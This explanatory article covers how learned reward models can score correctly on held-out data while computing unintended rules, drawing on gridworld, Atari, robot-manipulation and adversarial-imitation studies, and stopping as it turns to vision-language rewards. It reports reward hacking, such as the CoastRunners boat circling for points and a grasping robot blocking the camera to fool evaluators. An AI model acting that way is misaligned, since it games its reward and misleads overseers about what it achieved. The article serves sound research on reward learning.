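# Unexpected computations in learned reward functions

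## What is a learned reward function, and how can it be right for the wrong reason?

A learned reward function, or reward model, is a machine-learning model that scores behaviour, such as a robot's movement or a chatbot's answer, with a number. Developers use these scores to train a second system to behave in ways that score well. The method suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. Chatbots are the best-known case. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits training on a model of human preferences with much of ChatGPT's early success. For mathematics and code, developers now often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer, but they still use reward models for qualities that no program can check, such as style.

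A reward model can output the right reward for every input its developers check, yet compute it in a way none of them intended.

### Policies, rewards and returns

The second system learns by reinforcement learning: it acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so as to collect more. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the word also stands for the system as a whole. The return is the total reward over an episode, and many set-ups shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that the return is $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$

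Lambert uses CartPole, a standard exercise, as an illustration. The policy pushes a cart left or right along a track to balance a pole hinged to its top. Each step earns one point as long as the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart stays on the track. Keeping the pole up for 200 steps earns a return of 200 without discounting, or about 87 with a discount factor of 0.99. The set-up for language models is usually simpler. An episode is one prompt and one response, with a single score at the end and no discounting.

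Most things people want are harder to write as a reward than CartPole, whose reward fits on one line. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward for these tasks would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is not clear what function. A designer can write a rough approximation, but a policy will often satisfy it without doing what the designer wants. The true reward is the score the designer actually wants, whether or not anyone can write it down.

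Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so having a person score everything the policy does would take far too much human time. Instead, people judge a small sample of the behaviour, and a reward model learns to predict their judgments and then scores the rest. Christiano and colleagues collected human feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions, and taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human time.

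### Three ways to learn a reward

The simplest way to learn a reward function is by regression. If the true reward is available for some inputs, a developer can fit a model to predict it, which makes a good test of the method. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained reward models this way on simple games because they expected exact labels to give more faithful models than noisy human judgments would. Outcome reward models, which are used in practice, are trained in a similar way on answers already marked correct or incorrect, and they predict whether a new answer is correct.

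A reward function can also be learned from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which a human demonstrator's behaviour would be optimal. The method does not work when people cannot demonstrate the task, such as controlling a robot that has many joints and a body unlike ours. Even when they can, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.

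Most reward models for chatbots are trained on preference pairs, in which a person compares two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors instead compared video clips one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds over an average comparison. Fitting a reward model to such judgments and then training a policy on it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For language, developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, called the base model, by adding a small output layer that produces one number for the whole response.

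The Bradley–Terry model connects scores to preferences. If the reward model gives item $A$ the score $r(A)$ and item $B$ the score $r(B)$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

If $A$ scores 2 and the other option scores 1, the model predicts that a person will prefer $A$ 73% of the time, because $e^2 \approx 7.39$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$, and $7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) \approx 0.73$. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, because the prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. For a video clip, $r$ is the sum of the predicted rewards over its steps.

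Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

$$L = -\sum \log P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{rejected})$$

over all the pairs. If the person did choose $A$ in the example, the pair adds $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss. If the person chose $B$, it adds $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and the correction to the model is correspondingly stronger. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep-learning theory, sums the procedure up as logistic regression on reward differences. Nowhere does the loss ask why $A$ was better.

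The formula makes assumptions about people that are often false. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, that a single number can represent preferences, and that it makes no difference who is judging. But *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that agreement among annotators, and between annotators and researchers, ranged from 63% to 77% in three prominent language-model projects. Some developers allow for error. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which would change the 73% above to 71%.

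Researchers usually check the finished model by measuring its held-out accuracy, the share of preference pairs left out of training that it ranks the same way as the labels.

### Right outputs, wrong algorithm

Held-out accuracy measures whether the outputs are right, but it provides very little information about which algorithm produces them.

Michaud and colleagues imagine a system that learns a reward function by watching a human driver. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the system learns to assign positive reward to braking when the light is on. This looks fine in the recordings, because the driver brakes for good reasons and the light is on every time. But braking causes the light to come on, and the light plays no part in the driver's decision to brake.

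Suppose good braking should earn a reward of 1 and everything else 0. The intended rule rewards braking for a hazard, and the learned rule rewards braking with the light on.

| Situation | Intended rule | Learned rule | In the recordings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car brakes for a pedestrian, light on | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Car drives on along a clear road, light off | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Car brakes on a clear road, light on | 0 | 1 | No |
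| Car brakes for a pedestrian, bulb broken | 1 | 0 | No |

The rules agree on the first two rows, and more recordings of the same careful driver, including held-out ones, only add rows like these. The third row is dangerous because pressing the brake switches the light on, so a policy that trains on the learned rule can collect reward by braking anywhere.

The light is a spurious feature, a property that goes along with the true reward in the training data but is not a reason for it. A distribution shift is a change between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it receives later. The broken bulb is a shift that comes from outside, while the policy produces another through its own learning when it brakes on a clear road. This second kind is harder to avoid because reinforcement learning consists of trying new behaviour and keeping whatever scores well.

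The example is adapted from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), where there is no reward model and a network copies a driver's actions directly from camera images. With the dashboard in view, the network learns to brake only when the light is already on, so it drives badly. An identical network with the dashboard masked out drives well, even though it has less information. The paper also suggests a way to expose the error, since switching the light on or off by hand would not change the expert's braking. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still counts this kind of error as a hazard of imitation learning, with no fix that researchers have shown to carry over from one case to another.

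Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe a problem that applies to any learning system. Two settings of a network's parameters can both do well on the training data but differ on other data. Which one training arrives at depends on the network's built-in leanings towards some solutions and on accidents such as its random starting values. Casper and colleagues add that for reward models the ambiguity can persist even with unlimited training data. In one real example, a game reward model that Michaud and colleagues trained relied mainly on the score display.

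### Three failures that look alike

When a trained system competently does the wrong thing, the fault may lie in a reward that somebody wrote, a reward that a model learned, or the policy. Writers often conflate these. For instance, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists "specification gaming" and "goal misgeneralization" among the terms synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking. The distinction matters because each fault has to be fixed in a different place.

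The standard example of a bad hand-written reward is a boat race. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never needed to finish the race, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players. The reward worked as written, but the developers had wrongly assumed that a high score meant a good race.

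When a learned reward computes the wrong thing, as the brake-light reward does, nobody wrote a bad rule, and every label may be correct. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call it reward misidentification when a learned reward has low error on test data but a policy that optimises it behaves poorly by the true reward. This problem is easy to confuse with bad labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model that learns this preference has fitted its labels correctly, so the fault is closer to the one in CoastRunners, where the specification itself was wrong. In real preference data the two problems probably often occur together, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of what the labellers were responding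 to.

In the third failure, the reward is correct but the policy learns a different goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, because it had learned to move right. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

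A misidentified reward arises in the same way as the CoinRun failure, because the training data fit two rules and the model learned the wrong one. But its effect on the policy is the same as in CoastRunners. The policy maximises the wrong reward, so better training only improves its performance at the wrong task.

Bad behaviour may mean that the reward is wrong, or only that reinforcement learning failed to find a good policy for it, as Michaud and colleagues point out. Watching the policy is often not enough to tell which, but checking the score the bad behaviour receives can help. Circling in the lagoon scores high under the CoastRunners reward, and braking on a clear road scores high under the brake-light reward, so the reward is at fault in both cases. Running past the coin scores zero in CoinRun, so the policy is at fault there. Tien and colleagues used a version of this test on tasks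 where they knew the true reward, checking whether the learned reward ranked the bad policy above one trained on the true reward. The test does not settle every case, because a system can have both faults at once, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy gets high reward in ways that score badly on the true reward. The term describes the outcome, whether the reward was written or learned. The boat was reward hacking, but the CoinRun agent was not, because ignoring the coin also did badly on the reward it had trained on. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a stand-in for the true reward unhackable if raising the expected return on the stand-in can never lower the expected true return, and it shows that this condition is very demanding. This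 still leaves open how badly a policy must do to count as reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes that it counts when the optimised policy earns less true reward than some reference policy, such as ordinary human driving.

By either definition, a reward model can compute the wrong thing without any reward hacking. The brake-light reward does no harm unless someone trains a policy on it, and it may do none even then if the policy never brakes on a clear road.

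## What did reward models for simple games turn out to compute?

Michaud and colleagues fitted each of their reward models to the game's true reward, so bad labels could not explain the models' errors. The training data were transitions from an expert policy's play. Each transition is a single step, made up of a state $s$, the action $a$ taken there, and the next state $s'$. Casper and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a reward model can generalise badly even when its labels are correct.

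The study appeared at a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2020. Michaud and colleagues described it as, to the best of their knowledge, the first to apply neural-network interpretability methods, which are tools for working out how a trained network arrives at its outputs, to reward functions. The claim needs a small qualification, because Brown, Goo and colleagues had already printed heat maps of Atari reward models in an appendix to *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos had also fitted decision trees to a reward function in 2019 and studied the trees, although a simplified copy can leave out the flaw that matters. A reward can also be learned as a decision tree from the start, but *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024)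 notes that this can make it perform worse. Michaud and colleagues studied the trained network itself and ran experiments to test what their heat maps suggested.

### A gridworld with one goal

The simplest environment was a gridworld, a board on which an agent moves from square to square. The reward model received the board as an 11 × 11 greyscale image. In the version called CoinFlipGoal, a goal block sits in either the top left or the bottom right, chosen at random at the start of each episode. The agent earns 1 when it reaches and covers the goal, and 0 otherwise.

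The environment's code checks whether the agent in $s'$ is covering a goal block that was visible in $s$. The check needs both images because once the agent covers the goal, only $s$ shows where the goal was.

To find out which pixels their model used, Michaud and colleagues computed the gradient of its output. For each input pixel $x_i$, the derivative

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial x_i}$$

measures how fast the predicted reward changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. Plotting the size of this number for every pixel gives a saliency map, a picture of how strongly each part of the input affects the output. The method is cheap, but it only describes small changes around one particular input. A pixel can matter a great deal and still have a gradient near zero, if the output changes only once the pixel has changed by a lot.

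To the researchers' surprise, the maps showed far larger gradients for the pixels of $s'$ than for those of $s$, so the model seemed to use almost only the new image. Applying the environment's rule requires looking up the goal's position in $s$, so the model could not be following it. The researchers conjectured that it had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere in the new image, and 1 otherwise.

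In CoinFlipGoal this rule is always right. There is only one goal, and only the agent can hide it, so the goal disappears exactly when the agent reaches it. The rule is also arguably easier to learn, since it requires one image instead of a comparison of two.

Michaud and colleagues then tested the model on counterfactual inputs, which were transitions they made by hand that could never occur in CoinFlipGoal. The first had no goal block, and the model output a value close to 1, as if the agent had just reached a goal. The second had a goal in each of the two corners, and the agent had just reached one of them. The model output a value close to 0, although the correct reward was 1. The third had many goal blocks. The correct reward was again 1, but the model output a large negative number.

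The conjecture predicts the first two results but not the third, because the conjectured rule never goes below 0. Michaud and colleagues had first supposed that the model gives positive reward when no goal is present, but they concluded that it gives negative reward for the goals that are present. One formula with this property is 1 minus the number of visible goals. The paper does not propose this formula, which is only an illustration of how much a simple rule can account for.

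| Input | True reward | Conjectured rule | 1 minus visible goals | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal, agent elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | About 0 |
| One goal, agent on it | 1 | 1 | 1 | About 1 |
| No goal | 0 | 1 | 1 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, agent on one | 1 | 0 | 0 | Close to 0 |
| Two goals, agent on neither | 0 | 0 | −1 | Slightly negative |
| Many goals, agent on one | 1 | 0 | Well below 0 | Large negative number |

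The fifth row comes from TwoGoals, a second environment with a goal in both corners. The formula wrongly predicts −1 here. The outputs were only slightly below 0, so a second visible goal lowers the output much less than the first one does. In the last row the formula gets the sign right, but this is weak support because many other formulas would too. The model evidently does not count goals exactly. This is not very surprising, because its training images never contained two goals at once, or a goal anywhere but in the two corners, so the data did not determine what it should output for such boards.

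### Breakout and Seaquest

The researchers next trained reward models for two Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers. Each model received the four latest frames, shrunk to 84 × 84 greyscale pixels, and learned to output 1 on steps where the player scored and 0 on all others.

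A single pixel means little in these images because a ball or a submarine covers a block of them. Michaud and colleagues therefore used occlusion maps, which are made by obscuring one region of the image at a time and recording how much the output changes. They took their version from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017), which developed it for policies.

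The obvious way to obscure a region is to paint a grey square over it, but the square adds colour and edges of its own. As Greydanus and colleagues point out, a grey square might make an image classifier more confident that it is looking at an elephant. They blur the region instead:

$$\Phi(I, i, j) = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

Here $I$ is the original frame, $A$ is a blurred copy of it, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask $M$ is largest at the chosen point $(i, j)$ and fades towards 0 away from it, so the result is blurred around that point and sharp elsewhere. If the ball is there, the blur gives the network less information about its exact position. For a network with a single output, the region's saliency is half the squared change in that output. For a reward model, a blur that moves the prediction from 1 to 0.2 gives a saliency of 0.32, while one that moves it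 from 1 to 0.9 gives 0.005.

Greydanus and colleagues also tried the method on a case where they knew the answer. They trained networks to predict an expert's moves in three Atari games, and encoded the expert's most likely move in a row of "hint pixels" at the top of each frame. Control networks got random hint pixels and had to use the game itself. All of the networks scored at or above human level. The researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the difference was clear from the maps in all three games. This is good evidence that an occlusion map can expose a shortcut, at least when the cue occupies its own part of the screen.

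In Breakout, Michaud and colleagues found that the position of the ball mattered most to the reward model. This is sensible, since a point is coming when the ball is close to the bricks and moving towards them, but not when it is far away. In Seaquest, however, the region that mattered most consistently was the score display.

In Seaquest, the player earns points for hitting enemy submarines and sharks, for rescuing divers, and for any oxygen left on surfacing, according to the documentation of Gym, a library of standard reinforcement-learning tasks. A reward model that followed the intended rule would have to recognise all of these events. But the score display changes whenever any of them happens, so a model could predict the reward by comparing the latest frames to check whether the score's pixels have changed. It would not need to read the digits, because it only has to output 1 or 0.

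Breakout also displays a score, but its model did not take the same shortcut. Michaud and colleagues say this is because Seaquest updates the display in the same step as the reward, while Breakout updates it one step later. If the ball breaks a brick at step 10, the frame for step 10 still shows the old score, and the new score appears at step 11, when the reward is usually back to 0. The display therefore accurately records the previous step's reward but is little help in predicting the current one. This one-step delay seems to have determined whether the model had to learn anything about the game.

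The researchers then removed the score from the screen and ran the same models again. The Breakout model still output 0 and 1 at the right times, while the Seaquest model's predictions became far noisier. Blanking out part of an image makes it unfamiliar, which could disrupt a network's predictions even if it never used the score, but this had no visible effect in Breakout. The Seaquest predictions did not go flat, so the model had probably also learned something about the rest of the screen, and used the score display because it was more reliable.

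Other researchers had guessed that this could happen. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score in all seven of their Atari games because a model could in theory easily infer the reward from it. They also blanked out the count of enemy ships in Beam Rider and the speedometer in Enduro, a car race. Brown and colleagues, who learned rewards from ranked recordings of play, masked the score and the number of lives so that the network would not learn, for instance, to count the digits in the score. For Seaquest they also hid the oxygen meter and the number of divers found. Their heat maps for that game highlight nearby enemies and the player's submarine. Their model was trained differently from the one that used the score, so the comparison isn't clean, but the maps suggest that a network can learn about the action in Seaquest when the easy cues are missing.

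Masking removes only the cues that researchers have thought of. In Enduro, Brown and colleagues hid the bottom half of the dashboard, but their heat maps still show the network relying somewhat on the odometer. Their Pong model also had no score in its input, and it ended up giving higher reward to long games with no clear winner. The researchers took the heat maps as a sign that their networks were learning relevant features, which seems fair for Seaquest but a bit generous for Enduro.

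Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score display whenever researchers test reward learning on Atari games, since otherwise the test may be much easier than any real task. The *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, or seals, is a toolkit for evaluating reward learning. Most of its Atari environments still show the score by default, but it includes a tool for masking any part of the screen that could reveal the reward.

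### From a heat map to an explanation

Saliency maps take little effort to make and cover the whole input, so they are a good source of hypotheses. In the gridworld, though, the map showed only that the model used the new image. It displayed the size of each gradient but not its sign, so it would have looked the same whether a visible goal raised or lowered the reward. The hand-made counterfactual boards showed which it was, but such boards take longer to make and require a hypothesis to test.

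Many researchers have relied on saliency maps without running further experiments. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain how game-playing agents behave. Only three of the claims came with any further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues' own experiments show why this is a problem. One tested a policy for Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. A natural hypothesis was that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the display to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Each change affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died earlier, so the agent did depend on the display. But the display's saliency followed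 almost the same course under all four changes, even though some hurt the agent's performance much more than others. The saliency map correctly marked the display as important but gave almost no information about how the agent used it.

The same caution applies to the Seaquest reward model. The removal test confirmed that the model relied on the score display. The claim that it detects a change in the score's pixels rests on the difference in timing between the two games, which is convincing but indirect evidence. A more direct test would be to change the digits while nothing is happening in the game, as Atrey and colleagues did in Amidar, and check whether the model outputs 1.

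The Breakout result is also incomplete, because the map and the removal test show that the model uses the ball and doesn't need the score, but not what rule it applies to the ball. Atrey and colleagues studied a Breakout policy whose map highlighted the area around a gap in the wall of bricks, which suggested that the agent was aiming for gaps. When they shifted the bricks to the left, the gap became less salient, so the pattern depended at least partly on the gap's position.

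Michaud and colleagues tried four other attribution methods, meaning methods that divide a network's output among the parts of its input, and found that they performed poorly:

- Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a neutral input, such as a blank image, to the real one.
- DeepLIFT compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity on a reference input.
- Guided Grad-CAM combines a coarse map from a late layer of the network with a fine map of single pixels.
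- Shapley values average the difference a feature makes over many combinations of the other features.

The paper reports this in one sentence and gives no figures, so it is weak evidence against these methods in general. For integrated gradients in the gridworld, one possible reason is that the important feature was the absence of a visible goal. The method's attributions sum to the difference between the model's output on the real image and its output on the neutral one. If the neutral image is blank, it contains no visible goal, and neither does a board where the agent is covering the goal. The learned rule would give both images 1, so the pixel attributions would sum to zero. The plain gradient avoids this problem because it measures how the output would change if a goal began to appear.

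### Differences that do not matter

Even a correct account of what changes a reward model's output can be misleading, because some changes to a reward function don't affect which policy is best. For example, doubling every reward changes every non-zero output but leaves the best policy the same. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may barely change the outputs, yet it can lead the policy to the wrong state. Michaud and colleagues think the main weakness of saliency methods is that they treat all changes in the output as equally important. In their experiments, a policy trained on the distorted gridworld reward did almost as well in TwoGoals as one trained on the true reward.

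Potential shaping is the standard example of a harmless change. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state (unrelated to the blur above), and replace the reward $r(s, a, s')$ with

$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode, the amount added for arriving in a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of the episode, these terms sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. However, a saliency map of $r'$ may still highlight features that affect only $\Phi$.

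Jenner and Gleave (2022) followed up on the earlier study in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*. Before visualising a reward, they search for the $\Phi$ that makes it as simple as possible, for example by bringing most of its values close to zero. They tested this on a 10 × 10 gridworld with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Adding shaping, especially random shaping, made that reward very hard to recognise, and their procedure recovered something close to the original.

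Removing the shaping worked less well on learned rewards. For a model trained on preference pairs generated from the true reward, it made the goal somewhat easier to make out, but the result was still very noisy. A model trained on demonstrations was even further from the true reward. Jenner and Gleave argue that if the models had learned a shaped version of the true reward, removing the shaping should have removed the noise. The remaining noise therefore suggests that the models had learned something not equivalent to the true reward. Harmless shaping can explain some odd-looking rewards, but not all of them.

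The study by Michaud and colleagues covered only two gridworlds and two Atari games, all with images in which a person can easily pick out a goal, a ball or a score. Fitting the models to exact rewards was a good way to isolate the cause of the errors, but the results don't show how often models trained on human judgments go wrong in this way. The researchers also warn that their methods could create a false sense of security, because the methods are not guaranteed to reveal a problem.

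The researchers also had the advantage of knowing how the gridworld's code computed its reward, so a map with almost nothing highlighted in $s$ looked wrong to them. When a reward is learned from human preferences, there is no such code to compare it with.

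## Which false cues have reward models for robots and imitation learned?

A reward model that learns from human judgments can also go wrong when people misjudge what they see. OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), about work by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot trained to grasp objects using people's comparisons of video clips of its attempts. The policy learned to block the camera's view of the object with its hand, which looked like a grasp even though the hand held nothing.

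A single camera gives little information about depth, so a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it. If evaluators prefer clips in which the robot seems to hold the object, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reward the appearance of a grasp. Testing the model on held-out labels won't reveal the problem, because those labels contain the same mistake. OpenAI addressed it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. OpenAI's post doesn't report how often the evaluators were fooled, so the evidence is anecdotal.

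### Accurate reward models and failing robots

Tien and colleagues eliminated human error from the preferences by generating them from a known true reward. They used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. They trained each reward model on 52,326 preference pairs and tested it on 1,770 pairs from separate trajectories.

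| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Every learned reward gave a higher return to the policy trained on it than to the better policy trained on the true reward, so reinforcement learning did not cause the poor performance. In Feeding, for example, the returns were 277 and 124.

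The Feeding reward model had learned a signed difference instead of a distance. In most of the training data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Suppose $d$ is the spoon's position relative to the mouth in centimetres, positive in front of the face. At 10 cm, 5 cm and 0 cm, the rewards $-d$ and $-|d|$ are identical. But if the spoon goes 10 cm past the mouth, $-|d|$ falls back to −10 while $-d$ rises to +10. The learned reward behaved like $-d$, so it rewarded moving the spoon behind the person's head.

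In Reacher, the policy folded its arm and spun it very fast. The researchers found the cause by comparing a saliency map of the reward model with the range of each input during the spinning. High joint speeds were correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data, and the model had learned a small positive weight on speed. This weight had little effect on how the model ranked ordinary movements, but it produced a very high reward at the extreme speeds the policy reached. The model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but the training data did not include an arm spinning that fast.

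In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and a penalty on effort, so joint speed is a distractor. Removing all distractors greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly as the researchers added them back. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, where the model had misused a relevant input, the spoon's position.

Making the reward model larger did not reliably help either. Noisy preferences made the policies worse, often without lowering held-out accuracy. When simulated judges chose with some randomness, or skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, the reward models were at least as accurate as those trained with perfect judges, but the resulting policies were far worse. In one comparison, a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than one that was trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy.

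Missing information lowered success even more. When the Feeding reward model had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had all the relevant inputs. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the same information, so only the reward model needed it.

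Reward learning on the Itch Scratching task failed even with more data, a larger network, no distractors and perfect preferences. Performance improved drastically only when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully. Using a few variables loosely related to scratching was apparently much easier for the network to learn than the combination of contact, movement and force that makes a scratch.

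These experiments collected all the preferences before training the policy, which probably made the failures more likely. Christiano and colleagues had found that a Pong agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. They concluded that people should keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

### Discriminators that memorise the scene

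Adversarial imitation learns a reward from expert demonstrations, without anyone comparing clips. A classifier called a discriminator receives frames from the demonstrations and from the policy, and estimates the probability $D$ that a given frame came from the expert. The policy earns more reward for frames with a higher $D$. The two networks train together, so the discriminator must keep learning new differences between the expert's frames and the policy's as the policy improves. The best-known version is Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL).

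Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* on simulated robot arms, with 100 human demonstrations per task. In one task the arm had to lift a red block, and the score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which the task was solved. An improved version of GAIL scored about 165. When the researchers added two blocks irrelevant to the task, its score fell to about 30. A policy that simply copied the demonstrations did about as well with the extra blocks as without them, so the blocks did not make lifting harder.

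The discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. If the blocks started anywhere else, it could identify the frame as coming from the policy, however well the arm was lifting.

Two further tests support this explanation. The policy learned much better when its training episodes started with the blocks in positions taken from the demonstrations. The discriminator also scored 25 newly recorded demonstrations below 0.5, as if they came from the policy, while its scores for the training demonstrations approached 1. These held-out demonstrations revealed the memorisation because memorised positions don't carry over to new data. The signed difference in Feeding did carry over, so held-out accuracy didn't reveal it.

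The improved GAIL also did worse when the gripper in the demonstrations was a different colour from the one on the policy's robot, even though the researchers randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the images during training.

The problem gets worse as the policy improves. At first the discriminator can recognise the policy by its clumsiness, but once the policy lifts the block like an expert, only irrelevant details distinguish the two. The policy can't control where the blocks start or what colour its gripper is, so it gets a low reward whatever it does, and the reward contains little information about how to improve. This makes the problem different from reward hacking. Żołna and colleagues reached a score of about 180 with the extra blocks by penalising the discriminator for distinguishing the policy's first ten frames of each episode from the expert's, since the arm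 hasn't yet done anything useful in those frames. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) still warns that spurious features can lead an imitator to behaviour with no clear meaning.

### Rewards that pay an agent to survive

A discriminator can also produce a bad reward without using any false cue in the images. Its output is a probability, which a formula has to turn into a reward. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that the common formulas favour long or short episodes regardless of what the expert did. With natural logarithms, they give these rewards per step:

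| Formula | $D = 0.1$ | $D = 0.5$ | $D = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| $\log D$ | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

After an episode ends, the policy effectively receives zero reward. The first formula is always positive, so continuing the episode always earns more than ending it. The second is always negative, so the policy does best by ending the episode quickly, even by falling over. The third can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily recognises the policy, so $D$ is low, the reward is negative, and the policy again learns to end the episode early.

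The paper works through an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An alternative policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again, and then to the goal.

The best possible discriminator compares how often each move occurs in the two sets of behaviour. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the other policy's, so $D = 0.5$. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the other policy's, so $D = 0.5/(0.5+0.25) = 2/3$. The expert never moves back, so $D = 0$ for that move. Under the positive formula, the three rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. (The paper prints the first two as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms.) With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are

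$$R_{\text{expert}} = 0.69 + 0.99 \times 1.10 \approx 1.78$$

$$R_{\text{loop}} = 0.69 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.69 + 0.99^3 \times 1.10 \approx 2.44.$$

The loop earns more discounted reward than the expert's route, even though the discriminator is perfect and gives the backward move zero reward. With these rewards, the expert's route would earn more only if the discount factor were below about 0.73, far lower than the usual values.

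The bias can also make a reward look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a policy on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything, so every step earned a reward of 0.69. Without any information about the expert, the policy reached about a third of the expert's score and beat a policy that copied the demonstrations, because staying upright earns reward in Hopper. On tasks where a simulated arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the same formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

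The paper solves this by treating the end of the episode as a state that lasts forever and letting the discriminator learn a reward for it. Suppose that in the three-state example $D$ is 0.5 in this end state and the other rewards stay the same. The end state is then worth about 69 on arrival, and reaching it two steps later reduces the return by more than the loop adds. The expert's return becomes 69.7 and the loop's becomes 69.0.

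Christiano and colleagues had noticed a related information leak in their own tasks. Ending an episode when a robot falls reveals that falling is bad, even if the reward is hidden. They removed all variable-length episodes so that the policy would have to learn this from human feedback.

### Do vision-language models repeat these errors?

Many recent robot rewards come from vision-language models, which are pretrained on large amounts of images and text. Developers give such a model an instruction and a video of the robot, and it outputs a score. The same model can serve many tasks, and one might expect its general knowledge to protect it from crude shortcuts.

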